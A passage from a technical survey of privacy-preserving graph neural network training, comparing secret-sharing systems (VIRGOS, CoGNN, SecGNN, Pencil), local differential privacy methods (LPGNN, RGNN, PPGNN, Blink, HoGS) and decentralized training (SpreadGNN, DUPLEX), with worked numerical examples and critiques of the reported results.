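Participants in an enclave-based system depend on the processor's manufacturer, because it protects the keys behind every attestation and decides which machines count as up to date. Takagi and Hasegawa suggest that phones could leave the complicated checks to an outside service, such as one run by Intel, which would return only a pass or fail. A participant that used Intel's service would rely on Intel both to certify the machine and to check the certificate.

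Participants also depend on someone competent to review the code. Takagi and Hasegawa kept their part of the enclave program to about 700 lines, not counting libraries or the aggregation code, and used an automated tool to verify the basic protocol. A bank could pay an expert to review a program of that size, but few phone users could, so they rely on outside researchers to examine each new version.

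The physical attacks make it especially important who hosts the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors on an approved list. Both measures help when the host is independent of the operator. Google, however, runs its own data centres, so users have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware that is supposed to restrict it. A group of banks could rent the machine from a cloud company and have someone else operate the service, but the banks would then have to assume that the two do not collude.

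## VIRGOS: training by joint computation on secret shares

Sending data to an enclave requires trusting the maker of the chip, but multi-party computation needs no special hardware. The data holders split every number into secret shares and run the whole calculation on the shares, so no single machine holds the data in readable form.

*VIRGOS* applies this to two parties, one with the links and the other with the features. In its main example, a social network has the connections between people, a bank has the same people's statements, and together they want to predict who will repay a loan. VIRGOS keeps everything in secret shares throughout training, including the weights, the gradients and every intermediate vector, whereas VFGNN uses shares only for its first layer to save time.

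### Multiplying two secrets

Parties can add secrets by each adding their own shares. To multiply secrets, VIRGOS uses a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. The method needs a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers, $u$ and $v$, and their product, $w$. The parties receive shares of all three in advance.

Suppose the model has a weight $x = 6$, a customer has a feature $y = 7$, and the parties again keep only remainders after division by 100.

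| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $x$ | 80 | 26 | 6 |
| Feature $y$ | 33 | 74 | 7 |
| Random $u$ | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| Random $v$ | 90 | 14 | 4 |
| Product $w$ | 61 | 43 | 4 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of $u$ from its share of $x$, and its share of $v$ from its share of $y$. The parties exchange the results and add them up, which gives both of them $e = x - u = 5$ and $f = y - v = 3$.
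2. Since $x = e + u$ and $y = f + v$, the product is

$$xy = ef + ev + fu + w.$$

3. Party 1 computes its part from its own shares: 5 × 90 + 3 × 50 + 61 = 661, which leaves 61. Party 2 does the same and also adds $ef$: 15 + 5 × 14 + 3 × 51 + 43 = 281, which leaves 81.

The two results, 61 and 81, add up to 142, or 42 once the hundred is dropped, which is 6 × 7. The parties carry the two results into the next step of the calculation without combining them.

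The published 5 and 3 reveal nothing, because any weight and feature could have produced them with a suitable $u$ and $v$. But the parties need a new triple for each multiplication. If they used the same $u$ to hide two weights, subtracting one published number from the other would give the difference between the weights.

### A matrix made mostly of zeros

Neighbour aggregation is a matrix multiplication. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a non-zero entry wherever two nodes are linked. Multiplying $A$ by the feature table $X$ gives the sum of each node's neighbours' features, weighted if the links have weights.

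The simplest way to hide the links is to multiply every entry, including the zeros. But the Pubmed citation graph has 19,717 nodes, so its matrix has 389 million entries, and only about one in 4,400 marks a link. In the VIRGOS experiments, this method ran out of memory on Pubmed after using more than 28 gigabytes. Skipping the zeros would save nearly all the work, but the bank takes part in every multiplication, so it would learn which customers have links.

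### Turning links into reorderings

VIRGOS avoids this by splitting the matrix into simpler ones. Some of these are the same for every graph of a given size, so they can be public. The others only reorder numbers, keep them or set them to zero, or multiply them by link weights. For example, the chain of four accounts with features 1, 3, 5 and 7 has three links, each counted once in each direction, which makes six.

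1. The parties subtract from each feature the one before it, which gives 1, 2, 2, 2.
2. They spread these numbers over a list of six slots, one per link, sorted by the account where the link starts. Each number goes into its account's first slot, and the other slots get zeros: 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2.
3. They compute running totals: 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7. Every link now carries the feature of the account where it starts.
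4. They sort the list by the account where each link ends: 3, 1, 5, 3, 7, 5.
5. They compute running totals from the end, 24, 21, 20, 15, 12, 5, and keep the first one for each account: 24, 21, 15, 5.
6. They subtract from each total the one after it, which gives 3, 6, 10, 5. These are the correct neighbour sums for the four accounts.

The running totals and differences need only addition and subtraction, so each party computes them on its own shares. Only the reordering and selection depend on which nodes link to which.

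The social network and the bank can reorder the bank's features without either learning the other's input. The social network combines the real order with a random shuffle and sends the bank the result. The bank adds random numbers to its features and sends back the sums. The two parties then use matching random data, which they received in advance, to turn these messages into shares of the correctly reordered list.

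One multiplication by the adjacency matrix takes eight rounds of messages, however large the graph is. The traffic grows with the number of nodes and links instead of the square of the number of nodes. For a test matrix with 5,000 nodes and one link per node, traffic fell from 626 megabytes to 2.8 megabytes. Because of the extra rounds, the new method was slower than multiplying the full matrix for some graphs of 1,000 nodes on a network with a 50-millisecond delay.

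Both parties learn the number of nodes, features and links. *VIRGOS* argues that these totals put no particular person at risk. That seems reasonable for a single training run, but the parties might retrain every day. If one person joined on a given day and no other links changed, the bank would learn how many links that person has from the increase in the total number of links.

### The dealer who makes the random numbers

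VIRGOS relies on a third party, a dealer that produces the triples and random shuffles before training starts and has to follow the protocol. The dealer receives no data and takes no part in training, so its role is easier to fill than that of VFGNN's server, which receives a vector for every customer.

But the dealer knows every random number that hides the data. If the bank forwarded the social network's disguised order to the dealer, the dealer could undo the shuffle and recover the links. The social network could expose the bank's features in the same way. The two-party system therefore still has to assume that the dealer colludes with neither party.

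*VIRGOS* says it uses a dealer for simplicity, and that the two parties could produce the random data themselves with other cryptographic protocols. Without the dealer, neither party would have anyone to collude with, but producing the data could be slow. *CoGNN* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that preparing triples for matrices took over ten times as long as the calculation that used them.

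### Accuracy, traffic and time

The table compares VIRGOS with ordinary training, CoGNN's optimised version, and a version of VIRGOS that multiplies every entry of the matrix. Traffic and time are for one pass through the data on a network that carries 800 megabits per second.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 75.7% | 65.4% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy, VIRGOS | 76.0% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
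| Traffic, CoGNN | 0.82 GB | 1.40 GB | 4.33 GB |
| Traffic, VIRGOS | 0.33 GB | 0.56 GB | 1.27 GB |
| Time, every entry | 7.89 s | 13.20 s | Out of memory |
| Time, VIRGOS | 5.55 s | 8.35 s | 24.45 s |

Training on shares barely reduces accuracy. The small differences come from rounding, approximated functions and chance. The traffic comparison with CoGNN favours VIRGOS, because CoGNN has no dealer, so its parties prepare their own random data.

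The accuracy figures are for 300 passes, which would take about 28 minutes on Cora and two hours on Pubmed. On a network with a quarter of the bandwidth, one pass over Pubmed took 64 seconds. *VIRGOS* compares its running times only with those of other secure methods. As a rough comparison, Yao and colleagues completed a federated run on Cora without encryption in 12.1 seconds, on different machines and with a different training schedule.

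### Several banks and one graph

VIRGOS assumes that one party holds all the links, whereas CoGNN is for organisations, such as banks, that each hold part of a graph, with links between the parts.

In CoGNN, banks compute in pairs. Banks A and B jointly compute the messages along links from A's accounts to B's. For links between its own accounts, each bank works with the next bank on a fixed list. That partner also collects the other banks' shares of all messages to the first bank's accounts, so that the pair can add up the messages. The sums remain in shares, so bank A cannot use a2's neighbour sum to find b1's value, though it could with FedGCN. Each bank still learns how many accounts and internal links the others have.

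Zou and colleagues report accuracy close to that of training on pooled data. With Cora split between two parties, CoGNN was 3.87 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging without the cross-participant edges, and with five parties its advantage was 11.06 points. On Pubmed the advantage never exceeded two points, which may not justify the overhead.

One pass took 32.88 seconds with two parties and two fifths of Cora. With five parties and the whole graph, it took only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, because the pairs of parties work in parallel. Passing vectors along the links took at most 6% of the time. Most of the rest was spent multiplying by weights and computing nonlinear functions, which any neural network needs.

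The paper reports that CoGNN runs up to 123 times faster than an earlier approach in which two servers process the entire graph. Much of this speedup comes from multiplying the features by the weights before sending them along the links, so each node in Cora sends 16 numbers instead of 1,433. Without this and a related change, CoGNN was 6.7 to 8.5 times faster with five parties. The researchers had to rebuild the earlier system themselves, and they don't mention giving it the same improvements.

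CoGNN assumes that the banks do not collude. If bank A and its partner pooled their shares, they could read the messages that every other bank sends to A's accounts. Zou and colleagues argue that colluding banks would put their own data at risk. That risk is a weak deterrent for two banks that already trust each other and want to learn about a third.

### Handing the shares to three cloud companies

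A data owner may not want to take part in the computation. *SecGNN* (Wang, Zheng and Jia, 2022) describes a system in which the owner splits a graph into shares, sends them to cloud servers and goes offline. Two servers hold the shares and do most of the computation. A third supplies the triples and helps with lookups. Different companies run the three servers, for example Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

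SecGNN stores a list of neighbours for each node instead of the full matrix. To hide how many links a node has, the owner pads every list to the length of the longest with dummy neighbours, whose links have zero weight. In Cora, the longest list has 169 entries and the average node has four neighbours, so about 98% of the entries are dummies. To look up a neighbour's vector, the servers rotate the table of vectors by random amounts, so that the position a server reads doesn't reveal whose vector it is.

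Wang and colleagues report the same accuracy as ordinary training on all three citation graphs. On Cora, 30 training passes took about 45 minutes. After each pass, the servers also learn whether the error has stopped falling, because they need this information to decide when to stop training.

The published traffic figures are hard to compare. *VIRGOS* lists 18.99 gigabytes per pass for SecGNN on Cora, but Wang and colleagues report a total of 8.9 gigabytes for all 30 passes. That would be about 0.3 gigabytes per pass, roughly the same as VIRGOS. Their total is also hard to reconcile with their own measurement of 0.06 gigabytes for looking up a single node's features in Cora, because the padded lists have about 458,000 entries. Either they found a way to do many lookups at once with much less traffic, which the paper does not explain, or the total leaves out most of the lookups.

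Any two of the three companies could recover the whole graph by working together. Wang and colleagues expect the companies to avoid this to protect their commercial reputations. They also suggest that the owner could add noise and false links before sharing the data, which would limit the damage from collusion but reduce accuracy.

### The price of allowing collusion

*Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drops the non-collusion assumption. In its setting, a company wants to train its model on data from several providers, any of whom may collude with each other or with the company. One defence is to split every secret among all participants, so that it stays safe unless they all collude. But every participant then has to take part in every calculation, and each additional participant adds time and network traffic.

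Pencil instead trains with one provider at a time. The company and that provider run a two-party protocol without a third party, using homomorphic encryption and secret shares. After each step, the company receives the new weights and can switch to another provider without extra overhead.

Training this way is still slow, though Liu and colleagues report 10 to 260 times the throughput of earlier systems. A simple network took up to five hours to learn to recognize handwritten digits, which ordinary training can do in minutes. Adapting a larger, already trained network to a new set of images took up to eight hours.

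The design also gives up some privacy. Since the company sees the weights before and after each step, it can calculate each provider's update, the starting point for attacks such as GRAIN. Pencil therefore lets providers add noise to their updates. VIRGOS and CoGNN never reveal the weights during training.

Liu and colleagues tested Pencil on images, where each record belongs to one provider. In a payment graph, training on a link between two banks requires data from both in the same step, so training with one bank at a time would leave out these links.

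*CryptGNN* (Sen, Ma and Borcea, 2025) uses an already trained GNN to make predictions on secret shares. It needs no trusted server and remains secure even if all but one of the computing parties collude, but it does not train the model.

### False inputs and finished models

VIRGOS, CoGNN, SecGNN and Pencil all assume that everyone follows the protocol. In the multiplication example, party 1 could add 10 to its final share, which would change the product from 42 to 52. The basic method would not detect this. Protocols that detect such tampering take more computation and more messages.

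Even those protocols could not detect false data. A bank could invent features for its customers, or a social network could add links that do not exist, and the parties would still carry out the training correctly on that data. As with secure aggregation, no one can screen the inputs for poisoning because they are hidden.

The output of training can also reveal data that the shares concealed. At the end of CoGNN's training, each bank receives the final weights and the predictions for its own accounts. If the model simply predicted the mean of an account's neighbours, bank A could again work out b1's value, this time from the prediction for a2. A real model has several layers and usually returns only a few probabilities per account, so a bank would learn less from each prediction. *VIRGOS* explicitly excludes such leaks from its guarantees and suggests combining the system with differential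 privacy, which would lose some of the accuracy that training on shares preserves.

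## LPGNN: users add noise before anything leaves them

VIRGOS and similar systems hide the data throughout training, but they need several parties that do not collude. In *Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez (2020) proposed LPGNN, which needs only one server and does not require users to trust it with their features or labels. Each user adds noise to their data and sends the result once. The server then trains a GNN on the noisy data.

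LPGNN is meant to be run by a company, such as a social network or a dating app, that already knows its users' contacts but not, for example, which other apps they have installed. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez rejected federated learning for this setting because linked phones would have to exchange vectors many times in every pass through the data.

### One random bit

Privacy budgets for separate features add up. A user who reported all 1,433 features under a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 would have only about 0.0007 for each, so every reported value would be almost pure noise. LPGNN's multi-bit mechanism therefore has each user report only a few features.

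1. The phone picks $m$ of its $d$ features at random.
2. For each chosen feature, with a value $x$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it sends $x^* = 1$ with the probability below and $x^* = -1$ otherwise. For all other features it sends 0.

$$\Pr[x^* = 1] = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon/m}+1} + \frac{x-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon/m}-1}{e^{\varepsilon/m}+1}$$

3. The server corrects the bias by computing

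$$x' = \frac{d(\beta-\alpha)}{2m}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon/m}+1}{e^{\varepsilon/m}-1}\,x^* + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

Suppose each user has one feature between 0 and 1, one user's value is 0.8, and $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The user's phone sends 1 with probability 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.65, and −1 otherwise. The server turns a 1 into 1.5 and a −1 into −0.5. Both numbers are outside the feature's range, but their expected value is 0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.8.

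The noise is smallest when $m$ is about $\varepsilon/2.18$, rounded down but never below 1. A user with a budget below 4.36 therefore reports only one feature. On the Cora citation graph, each user sends one bit about one of 1,433 features. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the server scales this bit to about ±1,433, because on average only one user in 1,433 reports any given feature.

The phone stores its answer and repeats it if the server asks again, so the server cannot average out the noise. VFGNN's data holders, by contrast, use up more of the privacy budget in every iteration. In LPGNN's published algorithm, the server sends the phones the value of $\varepsilon$ to use, so the app would have to refuse values above a fixed limit.

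### Averaging over neighbours

In the one-feature example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.95, almost as large as the whole range of values. But the first step of a GNN averages over neighbours, so their independent errors partly cancel. With four neighbours the standard deviation falls to about 0.48, and with 100 to about 0.1. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of neighbours, so halving it takes four times as many neighbours.

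Nodes with few neighbours therefore get poor estimates, and most real graphs have many such nodes. The estimates also get worse as the number of features grows. When all of Cora's features are used, the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of about 38. Averaging over four neighbours, which is typical for Cora, only reduces it to about 19.

LPGNN reduces the noise with a step called KProp, which averages over neighbours several times before the GNN starts, with no weights or nonlinear functions in between. In the earlier chain of four accounts, a1's only neighbour is a2, so after one round a1 has a2's value with all its noise. After a second round, a1 has the mean of the values from a1 and b1, which contains less noise.

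At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, KProp raised accuracy by more than 20 points on the citation graphs Cora and Pubmed. It added about 6 points on a graph of Facebook pages and 10 on a graph of people who use the music service LastFM. Too many rounds make all nodes look alike, and on these last two graphs, which are better connected, accuracy began to fall after four rounds.

### Noisy labels

Users who have a label also add noise to it. With $c$ classes, the phone sends the true label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+c-1)$ and otherwise a random wrong one. Cora has seven classes, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ only 31% of the labels sent are true. A GNN trained directly on such labels was 25.5% accurate. LPGNN raised this to 69.3% with a procedure called Drop.

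1. The server combines the noisy labels within several steps of each node and takes the most common one as its estimate. This relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike.
2. The GNN predicts a label for each node. Before comparing predictions with estimates, the server applies the same noise probabilities and the same averaging to the predictions. The GNN can then learn the true labels instead of the blurred ones.
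3. The server has no clean labels for testing, so it checks the model against noisy ones. It rejects any version that matches more than 31% of them, because even a perfect model would match only 31% on average. A higher score suggests that the GNN has memorised noise.

### Accuracy by budget

The table shows LPGNN's accuracy with a feature budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ and different amounts of label noise. The total budget is the sum of the feature and label budgets.

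| Graph | Average links per node | Clean labels | Label ε = 2 | Label ε = 1 | Label ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 83.9% | 78.4% | 69.3% | 42.9% |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 82.9% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| LastFM | 7.3 | 84.9% | 85.7% | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| Facebook | 15.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 84.9% | 75.1% |

For comparison, Bhaila, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Differential Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, measured accuracies of 87.5% on Cora and 94.2% on Facebook without noise. Hiding the labels thus lowers accuracy far more than hiding the features, which takes off only a few points. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez report an accuracy loss of less than 10% on the three graphs other than Cora, even with a feature budget of 0.01 and a label budget of 1.

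That last result probably depends little on the features. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each user answers one question and has at most a 50.25% chance of answering correctly. All 2,708 answers on Cora together carry at most about 0.05 bits of information about the features, yet accuracy with clean labels was 68.0%. Nearly all of that accuracy must come from the links and labels. With a label budget of 1, raising the feature budget from 0.01 to 1 left accuracy on Facebook at about 85% and lowered it on Pubmed from 78.9% to 74.9%.

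Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez conclude that the features help, because replacing them with random numbers between 0 and 1 reduced accuracy on Cora from 63.0% to 26.4%. But averages of such numbers are all close to a half, whereas LPGNN's reports contain one large positive or negative number in a random position, which may act as a tag that helps the GNN distinguish nearby nodes from others. Coin flips sent through the same encoder would have been a better comparison.

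### Reconstructing the features

Bhaila and colleagues object that the usual test graphs suit the multi-bit mechanism especially well. About 99% of the feature values in these graphs are zero, which reduces the noise in the averages. They merged Cora's 1,433 features into 58 with fewer zeros and proposed a different method, RGNN. In RGNN, users send random values for the features they did not choose, and the server estimates the true frequency of each value.

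Suppose each user picks half of their yes-or-no features at random, answers truthfully for each of those with probability 3/4, and reports a coin flip for each of the others. If a share $\pi$ of a node's neighbours have a given feature, the expected share of yes reports for it is $3/8 + \pi/4$. If 45% report yes, the server estimates that $\pi$ is 0.3. The server does this for each node's neighbourhood and assigns the node the most likely value. It treats labels in a similar way.

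With a privacy budget of 1 per selected feature and 3 for the label, RGNN was 77.8% accurate on the modified Cora and 76.3% on Facebook, against 55.5% and 70.4% for LPGNN. RGNN was more accurate in 39 of 48 settings. But Bhaila and colleagues set LPGNN to select ten features, when its own formula gives at most four for the same total budget.

The stated privacy guarantee is also too strong. Ten answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ add up to 10, but Bhaila and colleagues give 8.3 for the Citeseer citation graph because choosing features at random adds uncertainty. The lower total holds if two possible records differ in only one feature, which the phone might skip. If they differ in all 53 merged features, the ten chosen features always differ, and the total stays at 10. Where the stated total is 0.3, the real total is 1.

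### Budgets that users choose

People differ in how much privacy they want. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (He, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) proposed PPGNN, which lets each user choose a privacy budget from a list. The largest budget is normally 32 times the smallest. The server gives more weight to neighbours whose reports contain less noise. For example, if the noise in two neighbours' reports has variances of 1 and 4, equal weights give an average with a variance of 1.25, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.8.

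PPGNN's noise mechanism reached 62.0% accuracy on Cora when the strictest privacy budget was 0.01, compared with 55.1% for the multi-bit mechanism. When the strictest budget was 1, the accuracies were 79.1% and 78.9%. The gain comes largely from users who accept less privacy. When all users chose the strictest level, PPGNN and LPGNN performed about equally well.

He and colleagues regard the chosen level as sensitive too, so the phone spends part of the budget adding noise to it. But in the published algorithm, the phone scales its feature report by a factor that depends on the true level. For a single feature, the factor is 2.16 with a feature budget of 1 and 1.31 with a budget of 2, so the server could infer the level from the size of the reported number. Sending only the sign would avoid this.

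### What the server still knows

LPGNN, RGNN and PPGNN all assume that the server has the complete graph. That may be acceptable for a social network that already stores its users' friendships, but a group of banks would have to hand over the payment links they most want to protect.

The server can also predict labels it never received by running the finished model on any user, as *Towards Private Learning on Decentralized Graphs with Local Differential Privacy* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2022) points out. On LastFM the label is the user's home country, and LPGNN predicted it correctly for 82.1% of test users with a label budget of 1. Differential privacy limits what the server learns from a user's own report, but the server can still learn about that user from their friends.

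### The arithmetic of false links

Each user can hide their links by listing a 1 for every person they are linked to and a 0 for everyone else, then flipping each entry with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This protects one entry at a time, which *Sok* (Mueller, Usynin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of differential privacy on graphs, calls edge-level protection. Hiding all of a person's links at once is harder, because by the usual rule for groups, a budget of $\varepsilon$ for one link becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ links.

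Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,278 links. Each link appears in two lists, so the lists contain 10,556 ones and about 7.32 million zeros.

| ε | Chance of a flip | True ones kept | False ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 7,700 | 1,970,000 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 10,100 | 347,000 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 10,500 | 49,000 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 10,500 | 6,700 |

Only about one entry in 700 is a real link, so flipping more than one zero in 700 produces more false links than there are true ones. To stay below that rate, $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 6.5. The threshold rises with the size of the graph. For a million accounts with ten links each, it is about 11.5, which makes a link 100,000 times as likely to be reported if it exists as if it does not.

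False links do more damage than noisy features because each one brings an unrelated node into the average. They also undermine KProp, which needs correct neighbours to cancel the noise in the features.

### Guessing which links are real

Solitude, a system by Lin and colleagues, hides both features and links. While training the GNN, its server learns a graph that stays close to the reported one but has fewer links. With a feature budget of 1 and a link budget of 7, Solitude was 66.4% accurate on Cora, compared with 50.9% for a GNN trained on the uncorrected data. LPGNN's averaging alone reached 62.5%, so most of the improvement came from reducing the noise in the features. At a link budget of 8, Solitude reached 79.0%.

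These link budgets offer little protection. At $\varepsilon = 7$, a user's list of 2,708 entries contains about two or three errors, so the server receives nearly every real link along with a few false ones. The labels of the training nodes are not private.

A server can do better by comparing the two reports it gets for each link. At $\varepsilon = 3$ on Cora, keeping only the links that both users report would leave about 4,800 true links and 8,200 false ones. The stated budget of 3 also understates the privacy loss for a link, because it covers only one entry in one user's list. The server gets two reports, so the real budget for the link is 6.

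In *Blink* (Zhu, Tan and Xiao, 2023), each user also sends a noisy count of their links. The server uses these counts to estimate how likely each link is before seeing the lists, then uses the lists to update the odds. If both users report the link, the server multiplies the odds by $e^{2\varepsilon}$. If neither does, it divides them by the same number, and if the reports conflict, it leaves them unchanged. For simplicity, this ignores the part of the privacy budget that the count uses.

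*HoGS* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the similarity of the two users' features, which uses none of the link budget. The paper compares the two methods using public features and a GCN.

| Graph | Blink, ε = 3 | HoGS, ε = 3 | Blink, ε = 4 | HoGS, ε = 4 | Blink, ε = 5 | HoGS, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.0% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| CiteSeer | 73.8% | 66.3% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 76.7% | 78.9% |
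| LastFM | 70.9% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 81.9% | 78.9% | 87.0% |

Blink's accuracy on CiteSeer is the same at $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 4$, which suggests that it discarded nearly all the links and relied on the features. HoGS did worse at $\varepsilon = 3$, presumably because it kept too many false links. It uses the similarity of two users as the prior probability that they are linked. If their similarity is 0.1 and both report a link at $\varepsilon = 3$, HoGS calculates a 98% probability that the link is real. On Cora, only about 37% of pairs in which both users report a link would really have one. Zhu and colleagues had already found that earlier GNNs with private links often did worse than networks that ignored links.

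HoGS can also hide features, with a total $\varepsilon$ of 3 to 8. Its feature budget covers a change in only one feature, while LPGNN's covers the whole record. For a user with 1,433 features, HoGS's feature budget for the whole record could be 1,433 times as large. The 2021 version of FedPerGNN has a similar gap between the budget for one entry and the budget for a whole upload.

### Reports that nobody can verify

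When users add their own noise, the server has to trust them to do it honestly. *Devil's Hand* (2025) examines attacks in which users poison the data they send to systems like LPGNN, and *Trust-But-Verify* (2026) proposes versions of these systems meant to resist such attacks. A malicious user of the multi-bit mechanism doesn't need to send an unusual value, because the server scales up a false bit just as it does an honest one. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, honest users also send the wrong bit up to a quarter of the time, so the server cannot identify a liar from a single report.

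## SpreadGNN: participants exchange models directly

LPGNN still needs a company to hold the graph and train the model. *SpreadGNN* (He, Ceyani and colleagues, 2021) removes the server altogether. It is designed for competing drug researchers who keep their molecules secret and may not accept anyone running a server. Each participant trains a GNN on its own molecules and exchanges weights directly with a few peers. Because each molecule is a separate graph held whole by one participant, the peers only need to replace the server's role in aggregating updates.

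### Averaging along a line

Suppose three participants, A, B and C, are connected in a line, so A and C each exchange weights only with B. Each model has one weight, and after local training these weights are 0.8, 1.4 and 0.5. A server would average them to 0.9. Without a server, A and C each add two thirds of their own weight to one third of B's, and B averages all three.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
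| After local training | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| After one exchange | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After two | 0.967 | 0.9 | 0.833 |
| After three | 0.944 | 0.9 | 0.856 |

A and C never communicate directly, but their weights reach each other through B. Each further exchange shrinks the gap between them by a third, and all three weights approach 0.9.

They reach the true average because each participant's weight has the same total influence on the next round. If each participant took a plain average of the weights it had, B's weight would enter three averages and A's only two, and the models would settle at about 0.97. The proof in *SpreadGNN* assumes equal influence, but the published algorithm divides by the size of each participant's own peer group, which gives equal influence only if all participants have the same number of peers, as in a ring.

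In real training, local steps keep pulling the models apart while the exchanges pull them together. He and colleagues prove that, for a small enough learning rate $\eta$, the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{2(F_1 - F_{\min})}{\eta T} + \eta L \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \eta L D\right), \quad \text{where } D = \tau\,\frac{1+\zeta^2}{1-\zeta^2} - 1.$$

Here $F_1$ is the initial error, $F_{\min}$ a lower limit on the error, $K$ the number of participants and $\tau$ the number of steps between exchanges. $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from sampling the data. The number $\zeta$ describes how slowly weights spread through the network. It is 2/3 for the line above and 0 if all three participants exchange with each other. With an exchange after every step, $D$ is 1.6 for the line and 0 for the full network.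 With an exchange every five steps, $D$ is 12 for the line and 4 for the full network. If the network splits into groups with no link between them, $\zeta$ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

### Results on molecules

The participants have also tested their molecules for different properties. One may know which molecules are toxic, and another which ones interact with a diabetes drug. SpreadGNN therefore adds a penalty to the training error to encourage similar final-layer weights for related properties. Each participant keeps its own table of how closely the properties are related and combines it with its peers' tables.

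He et al. simulated four participants for the SIDER dataset and eight for the others, and no two participants had labels for the same property. The table shows results for GraphSAGE. The first three rows show ranking scores, where random guessing would get 0.5. The QM8 row shows an average error, so lower is better.

| Data | Server, federated averaging | Server, with the penalty | SpreadGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
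| SIDER, side effects | 0.582 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| Tox21, toxicity | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.585 |
| MUV, biological activity | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| QM8, quantum properties | 0.0298 | 0.0362 | 0.0282 |

SpreadGNN beat federated averaging on all four datasets, and again with a graph attention network, but federated averaging did not include the penalty. Compared with server-based training that did include it, SpreadGNN did worse on SIDER and Tox21 and better on MUV and QM8, with both types of GNN.

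These tests are also weak evidence about the effect of removing the server, because every participant exchanged weights with every other in every round, and such a group can compute the same average as a server. The differences more likely come from how the two systems handle the penalty, or from chance.

A separate test on Tox21 limited how many peers each participant could exchange models with. SpreadGNN still beat federated averaging, and when each participant had two peers, a ring worked better than random links. A ring connects all participants indirectly, while random links may leave some cut off.

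### Links between devices

Participants that hold parts of one graph have to exchange embeddings as well as models. *Towards Communication-Efficient Decentralized Federated Graph Learning over Non-IID Data* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the traffic for ten devices training on a graph of Reddit posts. Embeddings accounted for 15.2 gigabytes and models for 0.91.

Their system, DUPLEX, reduces this traffic by jointly choosing each device's peers and the share of neighbours it samples. In every round, a coordinator collects each device's bandwidth, its training error and how much its model differs from its peers' models. A program trained by trial and error then sets the peer network and the sampling shares. Devices that are not peers in a round exchange no embeddings, so the peer network also determines which cross-participant edges the GNN can use.

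Wang and colleagues ran DUPLEX on 50 small computers connected wirelessly. The table compares its accuracy with the best of several other serverless methods, after full training and within a traffic limit.

| Graph | DUPLEX, full training | Best other | Traffic limit | DUPLEX, within limit | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 53.2% | 53.7% | 1.5 GB | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| Reddit posts | 88.2% | 89.3% | 10 GB | 88.3% | 85.7% |
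| Amazon products | 65.6% | 65.8% | 20 GB | 65.6% | 62.9% |

DUPLEX's final accuracy was no higher than that of the other methods, but it reached the same accuracy with 16.7% to 37.6% less traffic. The devices in these tests had only mildly different mixes of classes. When Wang and colleagues made the mixes very different, accuracy on Amazon products fell by 11.4% for DUPLEX and by 15.2% to 21.2% for the other methods. The comparison included no server-based system, so the effect of removing the server remains unknown.

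To protect raw features, each device computes the first layer from its own nodes only and shares embeddings for later layers. Wang and colleagues argue that other devices cannot reverse these embeddings because averaging destroys information about individual nodes. But a node with no neighbours on its own device is not averaged with any others, and the other devices have similar copies of the weights. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, time and traffic, but did not test any attacks.

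### What a peer can learn

A participant in ordinary federated averaging receives only the average model, while a peer in decentralized training receives individual models. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso showed in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) that this can give a peer as much information as a server has.

In the line above, A has a weight of 1.0 after the first exchange. Suppose A trains on its own data and sends B a weight of 1.1. B knows both numbers that went into the 1.0, because A has no other peer. B can subtract 1.0 from 1.1 and get 0.1, the change due to A's data alone. It can then apply gradient inversion, just as a server could.

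In general, this works whenever the attacker receives models from all of the target's peers. The attacker doesn't need to know who those peers are, because it can average different combinations of the models it has received and see which average best explains the target's next model. Once all the models are nearly identical, it only needs to subtract its own. Training is supposed to make the models nearly identical by the end, so participants cannot avoid this case.

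A malicious peer can also control the target's model. Suppose the target averages three weights equally: its own, 0.8, an honest peer's, 1.4, and the attacker's. To make the result 0.2, the attacker sends 3 × 0.2 − 0.8 − 1.4 = −1.6. This cancels the other contributions, so the attacker can install weights designed to make the next gradient reveal more about the target's data. The attacker has to send its weight last, once it knows the others, although Pasquini and colleagues got comparable results using weights from the previous round.

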